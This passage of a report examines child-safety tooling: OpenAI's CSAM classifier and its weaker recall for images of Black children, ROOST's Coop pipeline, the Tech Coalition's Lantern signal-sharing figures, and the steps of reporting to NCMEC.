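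NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports a test on images uploaded by users, in which OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would be roughly twice as likely to be right. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image and video generators, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. Another company, SafetyKit, found that the classifier caught 90% of drawings and animations that sexualize children. The 72% figure measures precision and the 90% figure measures recall, so they can't be compared.

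The most troubling results concern race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the tags are estimates based on US racial categories, which are a crude guide to appearance, and the test images may not match what circulates online. The makers of competing classifiers have published no comparable figures, so it is unknown whether their classifiers do any better.

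OpenAI also reports weaker results for the youngest children and has not tested the classifier on video. The card includes a warning that precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision in real use. For example, a classifier might catch 90% of abusive images and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. In a test set of 500 abusive and 500 harmless images, it would flag 450 correctly and 5 wrongly, for a precision of 99%. On a site where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads would include 100 abusive images. The classifier would catch 90 of them but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would fall below 1%. A small site that had planned its staffing around 99% precision would not have enough people to review the flagged images.

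The article praising the card has five authors, three of whom work at ROOST or Hugging Face, and ROOST connected the classifier to Coop, so they are not neutral. Their praise is still fair, because OpenAI published a result that embarrasses the company. Rodriguez and colleagues expect OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. ROOST is also putting pressure on other makers through Coop, which displays a model card for every outside detector and leaves the fields empty if the maker supplies nothing.

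One company's model card can't show which classifier is best, and OpenAI itself calls for shared, independent tests. Rebecca Portnoff, ROOST's first Scientific Fellow, is leading research into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools, and her work could help provide such tests. With so few classifiers available, any broad comparison would probably have to include Google's and OpenAI's, and both companies are founding partners of ROOST. Portnoff's findings will be more convincing if ROOST publishes the methods and lets an outside body such as NCMEC hold the test images.

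### What a download leaves out

Hugging Face distributes models of every kind and leaves users to decide what to do with them. ROOST helps safety teams compare models, write policies that a model can follow and connect detectors to a review system. The two roles complement each other, though Hugging Face's staff also work on documentation and ROOST's staff also work on testing.

A small team still has to pay for computing power, and the cost rises with every message it checks, even with PolicyLM or the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard. To know how often a model is wrong, the team also needs a few hundred labelled examples from its own service, in its users' languages. It can't lawfully collect examples of CSAM, so there it must rely on model cards until something like the closed servers exists.

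Reviewers are probably the hardest to find. Even at fal, more than a quarter of the high-confidence flags were not new abuse material, so someone has to check the images, and repeated exposure can damage a reviewer's mental health. Neither Hugging Face nor ROOST supplies reviewers.

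## The professional association and the child-safety coalition

The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) is a professional body for reviewers and the investigators, policy writers and engineers they work with. It serves individual practitioners rather than the companies that employ them. TSPA offers a curriculum and a library for people learning the field, and it hosts an annual conference, TrustCon. Adelin Cai, a former head of policy at Pinterest, co-founded TSPA and the Trust & Safety Foundation. A speaker biography from USENIX, a computing association, describes the foundation as affiliated with TSPA.

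The Tech Coalition's members are companies, and it deals only with the sexual exploitation of children. ROOST has ties to both the Coalition and the Trust & Safety Professional Association, but only the Coalition has handed part of its work to ROOST.

### ROOST at TrustCon

ROOST announced that it would speak on panels about open source collaboration and safety tools at the July 2025 conference in San Francisco. Shen was to moderate one called "Open Source Software for T&S: Unlocking Collaboration and Innovation", with leaders from several of ROOST's partners. ROOST announced Coop and Osprey the same month, so the speakers may well have discussed them. But ROOST didn't mention a demonstration in its preview, and attendees could not have installed either tool then, because ROOST had not yet released the code.

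A year later, people at TrustCon were asking more practical questions. Bertucio de Hollembeak, ROOST's chief operating officer, writes in *Releasing and consuming open source* that most of the conversations in 2025 were introductions to the idea of open source. In 2026, practitioners wanted to know how their own companies could release tools, or how to run Coop and Osprey. This is one person's impression, and people who seek out ROOST at a conference are probably keener on open source than the average attendee. The article lists no ROOST sessions at TrustCon 2026.

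Bertucio de Hollembeak gives two answers to the second question. A company can run the software on its own servers, which keeps its data in-house but makes it responsible for updates, or it can pay a vendor to run the software. One vendor, Musubi, already offers a hosted version of Coop with its own AI models added.

TrustCon also lets staff from rival companies meet. In *Defragging Trust & Safety*, Khan (2025) previewed a roundtable on criminals who take over accounts across several services. Khan argued that investigators need to build relationships and solve problems together, as well as exchange structured data. ROOST's working groups are useful for fixing software, but nobody would discuss a live investigation there because the groups are public.

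### Teaching and research

ROOST often has to explain trust and safety to software developers before it can interest them in its tools. Cassidy James Blaede, who manages ROOST's open source community, spoke at a 2026 conference to people building the fediverse, a network of thousands of independently run social sites that can exchange posts. Blaede asked roughly thirty of them whether they were familiar with trust and safety, and two raised their hands. For learning more, *T&S Across the Fediverse* (Blaede, 2026) recommends TSPA's curriculum and library, and a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Teaching Consortium.

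The slides for an earlier talk, Blaede and Bertucio's *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, teach the basics with an imaginary world where cats are evil. A platform there has to detect photos of cats, investigate who is spreading them, review unclear cases and ban the accounts responsible. For further study, the slides list only TSPA's curriculum and library. Blaede writes that ROOST "is about open source tools, not education", so ROOST can link to TSPA's courses instead of writing its own, and it needs no agreement to do so.

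A closer tie is through Shen, who co-chairs a research committee of the Trust & Safety Foundation with Joseph Seering. ROOST calls it the Tools Research Committee, while the foundation's *About the committee* calls it the Tooling Research Committee and puts its membership at 16. According to the foundation's *Collaborative research*, the committee is auditing the datasets used to evaluate safety tools, describing which tools a platform needs at each stage of its growth, and mapping existing tools.

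This work could help ROOST decide what to build next. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because a map of safety tools would presumably include Coop and Osprey, and Shen is in charge of both. The committee's members come from companies, universities and civil society, which should make it harder for any one member to favour a product.

ROOST has no documented formal agreement with TSPA or the Foundation. The relationship consists of conference appearances, recommended reading and Shen's seat on the committee.

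### Pathways, Lantern and Initiate

The Tech Coalition had 60 member companies at the end of 2025, 13 of which had joined that year, according to its *Annual transparency report 2025*. Its board consists of senior employees of those companies. Three of ROOST's four corporate founders, Google, OpenAI and Roblox, have seats on the board, and the fourth, Discord, is a member of the Coalition. François said ROOST would not be this kind of corporate membership organization.

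The Tech Coalition's Pathways programme gives free advice and resources to companies that are not members. One participant, the social app Wizz, improved its detection tools, set up reporting to NCMEC and updated its safety standards during 2025. It then met the membership criteria and joined, as did five other participants. The Tech Coalition can also sublicense PhotoDNA, Microsoft's system for recognizing known abuse images, to members and non-members.

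Companies use Lantern, which the Coalition launched in 2023, to share signals, which are clues that point to abuse crossing their services. In one case, Meta was helping the police investigate a man who appeared to be paying for the abuse of children, and it shared signals about him through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find 18 accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. It closed and reported the accounts. Without Meta's information, the payments would have been hard to recognize as unusual.

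Potapov's *How to build child safety capability without starting from scratch* explains that participation in Lantern is separate from membership of the Coalition. Technology companies and financial institutions may apply to join Lantern. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* says that an applicant must have a team able to investigate signals by hand and must disclose in its privacy policy how it shares users' information. It must also sign a legal agreement with the other participants. A company that receives a signal must do its own investigation before acting, and Lantern does not remove accounts automatically.

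By the end of 2025, 31 companies had enrolled, three of them financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year.

| Type of signal | Shared in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 32,729 |
| Account information | 6,941 |

In response, companies acted against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. These are minimum figures because reporting results is voluntary. The year 2025 produced almost half of all signals shared since the launch but under a fifth of the accounts acted against. A likely reason is that few signals concerned accounts. The Coalition reports a decline in account signals and wants participants to share more of them, and sooner, before the information goes stale.

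Initiate is the Coalition's annual hackathon. The 2026 event brought 56 people from 16 member companies to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco for two days, according to the Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026). Six companies tested a version of Google's CSAM classifier that works on numerical representations of images, so companies don't have to send Google the images. All six got it working, and several began adopting it. Nine companies worked on Lantern, and three of them connected their software to it for the first time.

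Eleven of the 16 companies tried OpenAI's tools, mostly gpt-oss-safeguard. They found it could turn long internal policy documents into instructions that a model can apply, though it still had trouble with context in mixed conversations. Several left planning trials on their live services. The Coalition published no accuracy figures and did not mention ROOST's work on the model.

### What the Coalition gave ROOST

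Sean Litton, then the Coalition's chief executive, explained its support in François's launch letter. He argued that children benefit whenever child-safety tools become easier to adopt, and hoped ROOST would get more companies to use them. Shen already knew the Coalition well from her time at Snap, when she co-chaired its working group on technical innovation, according to Columbia SIPA. ROOST also credits her with helping to launch Lantern.

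The clearest contribution came in June 2025, when the Coalition handed ROOST its office hours for companies that wanted to use Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), as ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* reports. HMA is Meta's open source program for hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse material. At the sessions, engineers get help installing HMA, solve problems live and meet other users. ROOST has since improved the documentation and is now one of HMA's core maintainers.

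In November 2026, ROOST thanked the Coalition, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Tech Against Terrorism in one sentence for "tools and hash database integrations", without saying which organization had supplied what. Meta created HMA, and Google and OpenAI provide classifiers. ROOST's guide *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)* names hash databases from NCMEC and Tech Against Terrorism, each of which requires credentials. It doesn't list a database from the Coalition or mention PhotoDNA. ROOST was therefore probably thanking the Coalition for the office hours, and perhaps for a set of codes that companies use when reporting CSAM.

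### From an upload to a report

Suppose a user of a small chat app uploads a photograph. The app sends it to Coop, and HMA calculates its hash using the PDQ method, which can recognize a picture even after slight changes. HMA compares the hash with its local copy of NCMEC's list, which it updates every five minutes by default. If the hash matches one on the list, Coop can put the case in a special queue for suspected CSAM.

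Coop's video matching is weaker because it uses MD5, a type of hash that changes completely if even one byte of the file changes, so somebody can evade it by trimming or compressing a known video. The Tech Coalition has worked with NCMEC, Meta, Google and the child-safety organization Thorn to hash more than 784,000 videos of abuse, so that companies with different video-matching systems can all check against NCMEC's collection. To get the same benefit, Coop would need to support a type of video hash that better tolerates changes to the file.

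A new photograph won't be on any list, but Coop can send it to a classifier from Google or OpenAI. If it scores above the threshold the app has chosen, it goes into the queue. User reports that mention CSAM go directly to the queue, and reviewers can add cases they find elsewhere.

Coop gathers all the suspect files from one user into a single case. It can blur images or show them in grey, and mute videos, to reduce the reviewer's distress. For each file that shows abuse, the reviewer selects one of four codes (A1, A2, B1 or B2) from the Tech Coalition's classification system. If a child appears to be in immediate danger, the reviewer marks the case as urgent. Coop sends the decision to the app, which then removes the photograph or suspends the account.

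Coop also prepares the report. According to ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline*, Coop requests the user's email and IP addresses from the app, adds any relevant messages, and sends everything to NCMEC. The platform can choose whether to build the connection that supplies these details, but without it Coop may send little more than the user's ID. In 2024, more than 8% of the technology industry's reports contained so little information that NCMEC could not tell where the crime had happened or which police force should investigate. A platform that doesn't build the connection risks submitting more reports like these.

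Another setting could cause a worse mistake. Coop sends reports to NCMEC's test system until the platform switches to the live one, and NCMEC discards test reports. This default keeps trial data out of the live system, but a small team that forgot to switch might believe it was reporting crimes when nobody was reading the reports. US law may also require the platform to keep the evidence for a year after a real report. Coop can send a reminder to the platform's own system but does not store the evidence for this purpose.

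| Step | What comes from outside | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Match known images | HMA from Meta, hashes from NCMEC | Anyone can use HMA, but NCMEC must issue credentials for the hashes |
| Assess new images | Classifiers from Google and OpenAI | Organizations that the provider approves, free of charge |
| Review and classify | Codes from the Tech Coalition | Any Coop user with trained reviewers |
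| Report | CyberTipline from NCMEC | Registered providers with NCMEC's approval and credentials |

### Open code and restricted data

ROOST can give Coop to anyone because the code contains no information about suspects or victims, whereas Lantern's signals do contain such information. If the Coalition published the signals, offenders could check whether a company had noticed their activity, and a mistaken signal could ruin an innocent person's reputation. Some of the suspects are children, and in 2025 the Coalition introduced a stricter procedure for their cases, under which a company shares the information only with the platform directly involved. Vetting companies makes sense for this kind of data, even though it excludes some that could use the data well.

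It also disadvantages small platforms. Blaede and Bertucio list long application processes among the field's main problems. Coop can help a platform qualify for free classifiers, but a platform with one part-time moderator would still struggle to join Lantern, which expects a dedicated team of investigators.

ROOST and the Coalition both run hackathons, promote OpenAI's and Google's tools, and help companies start matching hashes. The Coalition sponsored the child-safety sessions at TrustCon 2025, where ROOST also spoke, and held a private event for over 200 participants alongside the conference, according to the Tech Coalition's *TrustCon 2025 and TC Connect recap* (2025). But the two organizations reach different people. Only Coalition members took part in Initiate 2026, while ROOST's hackathon included universities and nonprofits.

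ROOST and the Coalition could naturally extend their joint work to improving reports to NCMEC. The Coalition's members have written a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM, with space for the prompts that produced it. ROOST is working with NCMEC on what information Coop includes in reports by default. If ROOST built the template into Coop, a two-person startup could file the same kind of report as a large AI company. Neither organization has announced such a plan, but ROOST promises in its roadmap that reports will follow common standards.

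Kyodo, a small messaging platform, spends $260 a month to run Coop, which is free software. According to ROOST, Kyodo found 19 child-safety threats in its first two weeks using Coop and reported all of them to NCMEC. Before that, it had to file every report by hand. ROOST also arranged a working session with NCMEC to improve the reports, which is help Kyodo would not have received by only downloading the software. ROOST does not say how many threats Kyodo was finding before it used Coop, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

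The $260 covers computing but not the work of Kyodo's six reviewers, who handled about 5,600 cases of all kinds in one week. At a minute per case, that would take 93 hours. If Kyodo paid $15 an hour, a week of review would cost about $1,400, more than five times its monthly bill for running Coop.
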